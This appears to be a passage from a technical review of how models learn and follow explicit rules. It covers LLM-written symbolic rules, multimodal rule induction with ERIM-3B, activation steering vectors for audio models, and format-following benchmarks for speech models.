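A new type of question needs new rules, which a programmer would normally write. Eiter and colleagues have a language model write them instead. The model receives the existing rules and an example that the system gets wrong. As in Logic-LM, the model uses the solver's feedback to repair rules that fail. The system also retests earlier examples to make sure a new rule doesn't make their answers wrong.

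Researchers deleted some of the 56 to 72 rules in three working systems and asked models to restore them. The systems covered photographs, geometric shapes and maps that resemble metro networks. The models needed only a few examples with known answers to produce correct rules. Prompting strategies such as chain of thought helped stronger models but sometimes hindered smaller ones.

In this method, the language model works from a symbolic description of the scene and never has to interpret the picture itself. The experiments therefore show only that models can write rules about visual facts. The solver can still give a wrong answer if those facts are wrong, as in the misread baggage query.

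Working out a rule from pictures is harder. In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models a few images with answers and asked for the answer to a new one. For example, if pictures of "2 ? 3" and "4 ? 5" have the answers 6 and 20, the hidden operation is multiplication. They tested several prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and compared them with a trained version of the same model, ERIM-3B. The figures are average percent accuracy on two benchmarks.

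| Method | VL-ICL | TrueMICL |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reasoning prompt | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| With sample reasoning about rules | 31.7 | 30.9 |
| Instruction to find and apply the rule | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| ERIM-3B | 78.5 | 61.9 |

Li, Jiang and colleagues conclude that prompting isn't enough and that models have to learn rule induction through training. They fine-tuned a model on a mix of direct answers and worked reasoning about rules, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right format.

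This is a counterexample to the idea that a suitable prompt can always replace training, but the gap is smaller than it appears in the table. All three prompts asked the model to reason before answering, which seems to hurt this small model on VL-ICL. When it answered directly, it averaged about 60% on the same five VL-ICL tasks, well above the best prompt in the table. The choice of tasks also favours training, because Li, Jiang and colleagues left out those that the untrained model already did well on.

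The experiment also does not show that explicit reasoning about rules produced most of the gain. The untrained model averaged 49.7% across all eight tasks when answering directly. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average to 68.2%, and the full method raised it to 72.3%.

The result also provides little evidence about larger models or about following a rule that someone has already written down. In fact, some of the training data came from a frozen 32-billion-parameter text model, QwQ-32B, which inferred the rules from written descriptions of the pictures. Li, Jiang and colleagues kept only its correct attempts, and the descriptions included every detail that mattered. Even so, a developer with a capable text model could try giving it written descriptions of the images before training anything.

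### What exists for sound

There is little evidence on sound. It consists of a handful of papers from late 2025 and 2026, mostly about reasoning and transcription, and hardly any of it concerns explicit rules.

Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of transfer from text, in *Nudging Hidden States*. They ran audio models on 100 written maths problems, with and without a short cue to reason step by step, and averaged the differences in activations to get a vector. They then added this vector while the models solved spoken problems with the same cue. For comparison, they made a second vector from spoken versions of the written problems. The table shows average percentage accuracy on four spoken benchmarks.

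| Model | Cue only | Cue and text vector | Cue and speech vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 50.7 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 57.9 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 77.7 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.5 | 35.9 | 31.9 |

The text vector improved every model's average score, and in Voxtral a vector made from ten written problems worked nearly as well as one made from 100. But the average gains are small, and some scores fell. Audio Flamingo 3 improved from 30.4% to 42.9% on elementary maths but dropped from 27.4% to 20.0% on college maths. Making the vector requires no answers, though Ieong and colleagues chose its strength and layers using a separate set of spoken problems with known answers.

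The closest test to a formatting rule concerns which script a model writes in. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Speech-Language Models*, found that models sometimes transcribed Russian or Arabic speech in Latin letters even when the prompt named the right script. They built a script vector for each language from 30 written sentences and no audio, then used it alongside a prompt and a separate vector for transcription. For Russian in Phi-4 Multimodal, the character error rate fell from 91.4% to 62.2%. For Arabic, it fell from 45.9% to 40.5% in Qwen2-Audio but rose from 100.6% to 102.4% in Phi-4, which doesn't officially support the language. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors.) The error rate counts ordinary transcription mistakes as well as letters in the wrong script, so it doesn't show how often the models used the right script.

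Baroudi and colleagues derived a transcription vector by pairing the same recordings with instructions to transcribe them and with instructions for other tasks, so the contrast was again in the text. On clean English speech, combining the vector with a prompt cut Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 2.9% to 2.5%. The vector alone gave 6.0%, so it didn't replace the instruction. In a separate test, a random vector of the same length made prompted transcription slightly worse, which suggests that the vector's direction matters.

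Contrasts between recordings have worked less well, at least for safety. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that vectors built from harmful and harmless speech failed to make models refuse, and derives the refusal vector from text instead. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) also relies on text, keeping the audio fixed and contrasting two written instructions, one to focus on the meaningful part of a recording and one to focus on all of it. This is convenient for a developer with a rule to enforce, because written instructions are much easier to produce than matched recordings.

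Audio models vary widely in how well they follow written rules. *ISA-Bench* (2025) tested nine of them and found that performance changed markedly with the wording of the instruction and the required format. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger models, had trouble with JSON. Examples can help a lot. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), a single example raised Phi-4 Multimodal's compliance with format instructions from 60.1% to 98.6%, but Qwen2-Audio reached only 57.1% with several. The examples taught the models the format but not the speech task, so correctly formatted answers were no more likely to be right.
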